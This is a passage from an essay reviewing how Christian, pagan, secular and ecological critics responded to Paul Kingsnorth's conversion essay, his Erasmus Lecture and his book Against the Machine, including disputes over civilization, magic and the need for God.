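Most Christian critics of the lecture agreed with Kingsnorth that nobody should adopt the faith as a tool. Trevin Wax, at The Gospel Coalition, called the lecture "the best kind of audacious", partly because Kingsnorth had delivered it for a magazine with a history of defending Christianity's contributions to culture. MercatorNet's *Christianity and civilization are allies, not enemies* accepts that change has to start with conversion of heart, but denies that the Gospel is opposed to all civilization. Anglican Ink's *In Defense of Christian Civilization* (2025) adds that someone can sincerely believe the faith and also value it as a civilizing force, which seems plainly right.

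The theologian Peter Leithart went further in First Things' *For Christian Civilization* (2024). He thinks that Christ reigns over everything, including power, and that a faithful church will shape the civilization around it. The longest reply, American Reformer's *Revealing the City of God*, is by a podcaster. He objects that a garden is already cultivated, and that even if cities came after sin, they are not necessarily sinful. Christianity spread first through the towns of the Roman Empire. Paul told the Romans to respect the authorities and pay their taxes, Joseph and Daniel served pagan kings, and the Bible begins in a garden but ends in a city that comes down from heaven. He adds that Christians have to eat and sometimes have to defend themselves, and that both are easier in organized groups.

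Kingsnorth answered his critics early in 2025 in a Substack essay, "The Vagabond King". American Reformer quotes its main argument, a distinction between culture and civilization. He believes Christian cultures can be real, "if temporary and imperfect". In his view, a culture grows from the bottom up, while rulers build a civilization from the top down by force. Christians, he says, have always been outsiders, even when Christianity was nominally in power. Leithart had told him by email that heaven is a city, and Kingsnorth admits that the thought "makes my blood run cold".

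Kingsnorth offers Matushka Olga, a village priest's wife in Alaska whom the Orthodox Church in America has since declared a saint, as a model of the outsider. *Paul Kingsnorth's Erasmus Lecture, Revisited* (Patheos, 2025), by one of the critics he was answering, warmly agrees with him about her and about the folly of trying to impose a Christian order. But the critic still cannot find a place for the great cathedrals in Kingsnorth's scheme. Politics played a part in building Notre Dame, but the critic thinks the cathedral glorifies God anyway.

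The distinction between culture and civilization improves his case because it gives him something to support, but it also changes the subject a little. In the lecture he defines civilization by cities, settled farming, states and accumulated surplus, and in the reply he defines it by coercion. These often occur together, but villagers can also coerce one another, as the cow rule at Törbel suggests, and a large institution can begin as charity. Around 370 Basil of Caesarea, one of the most revered Orthodox saints, built a complex outside his city to house the poor, travelers and the sick. It needed land, money, staff and the goodwill of officials. His friend Gregory of Nazianzus praised it as a new city.

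Kingsnorth is also much harder on Christian rulers than his own church has been. In the lecture he says there is no wisdom to be found in emperors, but the Orthodox honor Constantine as a saint, "equal to the apostles". The Byzantine form of a well-known Orthodox hymn to the Cross includes a prayer for the emperors' victory over the barbarians. The lecture's one modern example of unexpected Christian renewal is the resurgence of the Russian Church since 1980. In March 2024, seven months before the lecture, a council headed by that church's patriarch called Russia's war in Ukraine a holy war. Kingsnorth names only Western examples of civilizational Christianity, though it is thriving in the East.

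### Seeking a sacred center for the culture's sake

In the 2021 essay, Kingsnorth says that only a return to the sacred center of a real culture can heal the West. In the lecture, he says that it is a "deadly mistake" to revive Christianity in order to revive the culture. He can hold both views because some good things, such as sleep, come only to people who aren't aiming at them. "Cultures, I sometimes think, are built by accident," he says in the lecture. On this account, a culture grows up around people who worship God for his own sake, and nobody can get the culture by faking the worship.

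Kingsnorth held this position before 2024. The essay includes Lasch's warning against revering culture, just before the line about the sacred center. In a passage that the blogger ayjay quoted in *Paul Kingsnorth* (2023), Kingsnorth says that the Christians who lived through the fall of Rome had no plans for the dome of St. Peter's and were only trying to worship the true God. Graham Tomlin, a former Anglican bishop, argues similarly in a reply to the English politician Danny Kruger that the early Christians changed whole cultures without setting out to build a Christian civilization or lobby Caesar for Christian laws.

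But this leaves some of Kingsnorth's readers in an odd position. Suppose a woman is convinced by the 2021 essay's argument from limits. She now believes that her culture will not recover without a sacred order, but she has had no dream, vision or overwhelming moment at a school concert. Kingsnorth has given her a strong social reason to want Christianity to be true, yet in the lecture he tells her not to act on it. She might still go to church to see whether it is true, and he could hardly object, since he went looking for a religion himself partly because he thought the ecological crisis was a spiritual one. Hirsi Ali's reasons were political rather than ecological, but she too began with a civilization in trouble.

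His larger claim, that Christ's teaching makes any civilization impossible, is much harder to fit with what he wrote in 2021. In the essay he says that every culture, up to "the largest civilization", has had a spiritual core. In "The Dream of the Rood", that same spring, Kingsnorth described Christendom as a 1,500-year civilization that one sacred story had shaped in every part, and he mourned its cathedrals and its Bach. He still held this view after the lecture. Muehlenberg (2026), in *Raging Against the Machine*, quotes the 2025 book, where Kingsnorth writes that the West was Christendom, that Christendom died, and that a culture with no sacred order is "a dangerous place to be". Humanum Review's *A Manifesto for Our Technocratic Idolatries* traces that idea of sacred order to the sociology of religion rather than to theology, which may be why it is so hard to reconcile with the lecture.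 A sociologist can regret the death of Christendom because of what it held together, but if Kingsnorth was right in New York, Christendom was a misunderstanding of Christ from the beginning, and a Christian has much less reason to mourn it.

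## How Christian, pagan and secular readers answered

Readers of the 2021 essay mostly praised it. The serious objections came later, when Kingsnorth moved from describing his own life to making claims about everyone's, first in his Substack essays and then in *Against the Machine* (2025), which grew out of them. Readers can't disprove his account of feeling sick in a coven's kitchen, but anyone who has read Aquinas or practiced magic can dispute what he says about those subjects.

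### Christians on the essay

Rod Dreher, a convert to Orthodoxy, told readers of The American Conservative to drop everything and read the essay. He wrote that Kingsnorth never went looking for Jesus, but "Jesus came for him." Dreher also argued that the American right was fighting the Machine with the Machine because it has no sacred order to defend. Voting for conservatives may slow the decline, he wrote, but "it's not the way out". Most of this political argument comes from "The Dream of the Rood", which Kingsnorth had posted the same day, while the First Things essay gives the culture war one paragraph.

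Van Maren called the First Things essay "magnificent" in *The Last Dregs of Christendom*, his 2021 interview with Kingsnorth. Kingsnorth told him that liberalism was collapsing because it had "no real foundation other than individualism". An editor at the conservative website Hot Air, who shared a passage from the essay at Christmas 2023, called it "brilliant". Jeff Bilbro, reviewing Kingsnorth's 2025 book for the mostly Protestant magazine Mere Orthodoxy, still ranked the essay among the best he had ever read.

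Gene Veith, an American Lutheran, read the essay as a guide for missionaries. In *The Conversion of a “Spiritual but Not Religious” Secularist*, written for Patheos about a year after Kingsnorth's baptism, he urged anyone who wants to convert secular people to study it closely and notice how little interest Kingsnorth had in the watered-down Christianity that churches design for people like him. The trendy vicar in the essay, with his jeans and soap operas, had been trying to reach boys like Kingsnorth.

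Veith then wondered whether Kingsnorth could have found the same things in a Lutheran congregation. He said that Lutherans also teach that God is present everywhere, and worried that they hide this teaching to seem welcoming. He has a good case, since Luther wrote in 1527 that God is present in a single grain. Kingsnorth's essay compares Orthodoxy only with the Church of England of his schooldays, so it gives no reason to think that only the Orthodox could have helped him. He came closer to an answer in *The Sacred & The Machine*, a conversation that he and the druid Rhyd Wildermuth published in 2022. He told Wildermuth that he wasn't suggesting everyone should become Orthodox. He wanted to recover the "wild Christianity" of the early monks of Skellig Michael and Lindisfarne, who belonged to the Latin West.

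Dreher, Van Maren, Veith and Bilbro were all Christians before they read the essay. Their praise shows that the essay moved believers, but it can't confirm Dreher's prediction that Kingsnorth's example would open other people to the faith.

### Christian doubts about *Against the Machine*

*Sage Against the Machine*, one of the warmest reviews of Kingsnorth's book, appeared in First Things, which had also published the essay. The reviewer recalls a Cambridge don who compared American scholars to electricians, who twist wires together, and English scholars to dentists, who drill down to the root. He sees Kingsnorth as an English electrician. He thinks Kingsnorth's vision is true and wishes he had written the book himself, but he wants more depth. For example, Kingsnorth gets from Augustine and Aquinas to Descartes in one sentence. He also tells readers to forget about defending the West, then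 calls for a "restoration" in the same paragraph.

He also writes that reason "has always been little more than a fiction", and this worries the reviewer most, because people who want to resist the Machine must use reason to say that its picture of the world is false. The reviewer would rather recover Aquinas's older idea of the intellect as a power of seeing into things than leave reason to the engineers. Kingsnorth was more careful in the 2021 essay, where he denied that his faith was irrational.

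In November 2025, a reviewer for the Catholic magazine Crisis asked whether the outlook of Kingsnorth's book is Christian at all. The reviewer noticed how much the book owes to Simone Weil, a French philosopher who stayed outside the church, and to Karl Marx's account of the merchant class. Kingsnorth's models of resistance are the hill peoples of Southeast Asia, who kept moving to escape governments, and his closing advice is to "raindance on the astroturf". The reviewer thought a Christian should ask the simpler question of how to follow Christ in whatever circumstances he has.

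That is nearly how the 2021 essay ends, where Kingsnorth resolves to pick up his cross and start walking. He also told Wildermuth that the work begins with getting "our hearts and spirits" in order. On this point the complaint is really that the book has less of Christ in it than the essay had. The real disagreement is over the factual question of whether Christian culture in the West is alive. The Crisis reviewer says it is and that Christians should revive it further, while Kingsnorth says it is dead. In the 2021 census, fewer than half the people of England and Wales called themselves Christian, so he seems closer to the truth about his own country.

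Charles Carman, in The New Atlantis, found many of the book's big claims "too vague to call either correct or incorrect". If ambition and the wish for control are signs of the Machine, it's hard to name anyone who isn't part of it. He also pointed out that Kingsnorth plays down a disagreement with one of his main authorities, the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, who argues that the West relies too heavily on the analytical left half of the brain. Kingsnorth uses this argument against reason and science more or less as a whole, but McGilchrist says in the same book that he is "passionately opposed" to people who want to give up clarity and precision.

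Carman still thinks the warning deserves action. He compares Kingsnorth to Mrs. Pengelley in an Agatha Christie story, who tells the detective Hercule Poirot that somebody is slowly poisoning her. Poirot waits a day before taking the train, and she dies. Carman says that anyone who waits to be certain about a slow poison will act too late.

It's a good comparison, and it can be taken further than Carman takes it. Mrs. Pengelley is right that she is being poisoned, but she suspects her husband, and the murderer is her niece's fiancé. If Poirot had believed her completely and had the husband locked up, she would probably have died anyway. Similarly, a reader who shares Kingsnorth's alarm still has to know whether the culprit is capitalism, computers, rationalism or the human heart, because each calls for a different remedy. Bilbro excuses the imprecision by saying that Kingsnorth is a storyteller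 looking for something deeper than analysis. That defense is fairer for a poem than for a warning that people are supposed to act on.

### Is magic control or participation?

Kingsnorth had been a pagan before he became a Christian. A columnist at *Witches & Pagans* who admired *The Wake* wrote, in response to news of the baptism rather than to the essay, "My heart hurts to hear his words, but I understand them." The columnist admitted that organized religion offers stability, depth and continuity that the modern paganisms mostly don't, and added that being dipped in the Shannon was probably closer to nature than most pagan initiations.

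John Michael Greer, an American writer on the occult and former head of a druid order, was much less gentle. He was annoyed by Kingsnorth's Substack essay *Do What Thou Wilt*, from the summer of 2021, and not by the conversion itself. The essay starts from Ireland's new rule keeping people without a Covid vaccination certificate out of cafés and pubs, and from the slogan "Follow The Science". Kingsnorth argues that science and magic grew up together and have the same aim. Isaac Newton wrote more about alchemy than about physics. Francis Bacon wanted to enlarge "human empire", and the occultist Aleister Crowley defined magic as "causing change to occur in conformity with the will". Kingsnorth says that the two men could swap definitions without anybody noticing. In his view, Crowley's motto, "do what thou wilt", has become the motto of the Machine, and the Christian answer to it is "thy will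 be done".

Bacon's words come from his story *New Atlantis*, where they describe the purpose of an imaginary research college. They aren't quite a definition of science, but they show what he hoped science would achieve.

Greer replied at the end of September 2021 in Ecosophia's *The Way of Participation*. He defined magic as "the art and science of participation in the spiritual forces of the cosmos". He said that creative power flows from a divine source through every being, and that people learn to join in with it through meditation, divination and daily ritual. He conceded that there is another kind of magic, in which people summon spirits and demand cash from them. But he traced most of it to the grimoires, cheap spell manuals that early printers sold to the gullible, and said that judging magic by these was like judging Christianity by its inquisitions. He also pointed out that Kingsnorth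 had quoted only half of Crowley's motto, leaving out "Love is the Law, Love under Will", and that by "will" Crowley meant a person's deepest nature rather than his whims. Greer joked that Kingsnorth should send back his initiation cord "and ask for a refund" if his coven had never taught him any of this.

Kingsnorth replied rather graciously in the comments, and removed the essay's paywall so that people could read what they were condemning. He said he had never condemned all magic, and the essay supports this. In it, he accepts that a magician may only want to bring a friend luck, as a scientist may only want to cure cancer. But he said that the people who taught him took grimoires very seriously, and that half of the spells Wiccans work are attempts to get something. He added that Greer sounded like a hardline Catholic or Orthodox Christian talking about everything since Luther when he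 dismissed such magic as a debased form of an older tradition.

Each of them is right about part of the history. The philosopher Iamblichus, whom Greer cites, taught around 300 that ritual makes the worshipper fit to share in the gods rather than compelling them, which is close to Greer's own language of participation. But magic for control is far older than the printing press. Papyri from Roman Egypt contain spells to force a woman to fall in love, and some threaten the gods if they don't help. Greer can argue that this kind of magic is worse, but it was hardly marginal.

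Greer and Kingsnorth agree about more than their quarrel suggests. When a reader asked Greer about the will, he answered that some mystics try to align their own will with God's, and he was happy to count that as magic. Kingsnorth would call it prayer. They still disagree about the number of gods, and Wildermuth sides with Greer on this. Wildermuth was an enthusiastic American evangelical as a teenager. He then went looking for a God present in nature, partly through reading C. S. Lewis and Chesterton, and "found that divine to be plural". In a friendly but firm reply, Kingsnorth said that the mountains and woods deserve veneration, but that worshipping them is "a category error", and that in his experience people who try it often end up worshipping themselves.

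### Secular and ecological readers

In *The Free Press touts faith again* (2025), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, the American evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne asked how Kingsnorth knows that there is a god and that Christianity is the true religion. Coyne was replying to a magazine excerpt from Kingsnorth's book *Against the Machine*, and said he wouldn't read the rest. Much of the excerpt, including the passage about the throne at the heart of every culture, reuses Kingsnorth's "The Dream of the Rood". Coyne was therefore in effect answering an argument that Kingsnorth had made in the same month as the First Things essay.

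Coyne supposes that Kingsnorth gets "God vibes", which is rude but not far off. Kingsnorth had told The Free Press that becoming a Christian wasn't a "rational choice", and in the essay he simply knew. His best defense is that the faith kept making sense of his life after the moment of certainty had passed. That may well entitle him to go on believing, but it does less to answer Coyne's question about Christianity in particular, because Kingsnorth's school friend who had been to Mecca could presumably say the same about Islam.

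Oswald Spengler thought that educated people in every declining civilization return to the old religion, and Greer had placed Kingsnorth in the first wave of them. Kingsnorth agreed that his conversion fitted the timetable "like a glove", and at Christmas 2023 he announced a "second religiousness" in an UnHerd article. *Paul Kingsnorth’s new religiousness*, by Monk, is a rationalist reply to that article. If Spengler's timetable holds for every civilization, whatever its gods, then conversions like Kingsnorth's reflect the state of the civilization and are weak evidence that the religion is true.

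Coyne is less fair when he concludes that, on Kingsnorth's view, most people on earth are going to hell. In the passages Coyne quotes, Kingsnorth writes that the way back to Eden leads through the cross, but he doesn't mention hell, and he had told Wildermuth that the Christian path of humility increasingly looked to him the same as the Dao. Coyne also says that people can get their morals from reason, and that secular northern Europe doesn't seem to lack meaning. He expects Kingsnorth to answer that such countries are living off their Christian past. Kingsnorth does say this of the England he grew up in, which was "surviving on spiritual credit". He doesn't say when the credit runs out, so a contented, secular Denmark can't yet show whether he is right.

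Patrick Curry, who writes on ecological ethics, is a more awkward critic because he agrees with so much. In *Opposing the machine*, published in The Ecological Citizen in April 2026, he welcomes the book's attack on growth, technology and corporate environmentalism, but says that Kingsnorth went wrong when he turned to God and that the world "doesn't need God to enchant it". In Curry's account, Plato and Paul divided the world into spirit and matter, and Descartes hardened the division into mind and mechanism. Materialists kept the matter and believers the spirit, but neither left anything sacred in the living earth, so people felt free to use it up. On this view, answering materialism with a God above nature only means changing sides within the same division.

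Kingsnorth accepts about half of this. In *Do What Thou Wilt* he too complains, following Philip Sherrard, that Western theologians placed God beyond the world rather than within it. In the 2021 essay, God is present everywhere in the world. "Disembodied spirituality", Curry's phrase for what he opposes, poorly describes a church with icons, incense and freezing rivers, whose central claim is that God took a body. Curry might have seen this better in the essay than in the book, where, as he notes, Kingsnorth mentions God as little as possible.

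Some of Curry's other charges are harder to answer. Kingsnorth has written that premodern women had "more agency and power" than women now. Curry replies that they often couldn't inherit property or study, and had no legal remedy against rape within the family. This objection applies to the "past" that Kingsnorth, in his book, tells people to put down roots in, but not to the First Things essay, which doesn't discuss the position of women. Curry weakens his case a little when he warns about the company Kingsnorth keeps and calls Dreher a leader of white evangelical Christianity, since Dreher belongs to the same church as Kingsnorth.

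Another green reader went further and accused Kingsnorth of sliding into "proto-fascism" after his conversion. The accusation, which comes without examples, is in a note to visitors on the website that carries the *A Smaller Vision* extract (Kingsnorth, 2021), which called for a return to cyclical ideas of time. In the essay, Kingsnorth rejects both sides of the culture war as "profane", and in a passage of the book quoted by Mere Orthodoxy, he says that immigrants "didn't strip the soul out of the nations of the West. We did." By contrast, the Crisis reviewer thought he sounded like Marx.

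Repp's review of Kingsnorth's book in Philosophy Now objects to its contradictions and doesn't argue against God. Repp finds Kingsnorth remarkably sane for someone who shares many ideas with Ted Kaczynski, the American who mailed bombs to scientists and businessmen, but he loses patience when Kingsnorth attacks cars and then praises his own Volkswagen camper van. Kingsnorth also mocks individualism and misses the powerful monarchs of old, yet warns that the Machine will bring totalitarian rule. Repp thinks somebody could resolve these tensions, but that Kingsnorth doesn't seem to notice them. Repp also can't find a clear alternative to the Machine in the book. Kingsnorth recommends a "moral economy" of local ties and human-scale work, but doesn't say when or where one existed.

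Kingsnorth does name people who fought for something like it, and Repp lists them: the Luddites, the Fen Tigers who resisted the draining of the English fens, and the Zapatistas of Mexico. Törbel, with its rule about cows, would have been a good example too. Kingsnorth told Wildermuth that any escape has to be small and local, because if people turned it into a global ideology, "we're back where we started again". That explains why he has no blueprint for the world, but he could still describe one village.

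### God, nature and the Machine

Kingsnorth is plainest on whether limits need a god. He says on his website that no society lasts long without "some understanding of the divine, and some obedience to its will". Greer and Wildermuth could nearly agree if he allowed for many gods. Coyne couldn't, but he also doesn't think a lack of limits is the trouble, and he doubts that life has got worse since 1500. Curry is the hard case for Kingsnorth, because he wants limits just as much and counts humility among the chief virtues, but gets along without God. Kingsnorth has said that a culture's sacred order could be Daoist, and Curry quotes the *Daodejing* on the earth as the mother of all things. By Kingsnorth's own test, then, Curry already has what a culture needs, so limits may depend on people revering something, but it doesn't have to be a god.

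Kingsnorth thinks nature can't serve as an object of worship for long. He told Wildermuth that he had "sort-of worshipped" it for years because he didn't know what he was longing for, and he quoted a saying he thought came from an Orthodox saint, that nature is our sister and not our mother. G. K. Chesterton had written much the same in *Orthodoxy* in 1908, when he was still an Anglican. There is a decent argument for the saying. Nature includes smallpox as well as mountains, so anyone who takes instruction from nature alone has to choose which parts to obey, and needs a standard for choosing. A God beyond nature could supply one. Curry could answer that believers also choose among the commands in their scriptures. Both men would protect the same woods, so ecology won't settle their disagreement.

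Kingsnorth makes his best case that the Machine is one thing in his talk with Wildermuth. He says technology isn't neutral, because cars redesign a landscape, smartphones change how people think, and the electric light changed what night is. These examples are true and show that each invention has effects nobody chose, but they don't show that the inventions belong to a single system with a single aim. Curry asks whether Kingsnorth's rejection of modernity covers antibiotics and anesthesia. If the Machine is one thing, it should, and nobody could consistently refuse a smartphone and accept an injection at the dentist's. If it is many things, people can judge them one at a time. Kingsnorth has given up his smartphone but kept his laptop, because he can't feed his family without it, and he calls his camper van the best thing he ever bought.
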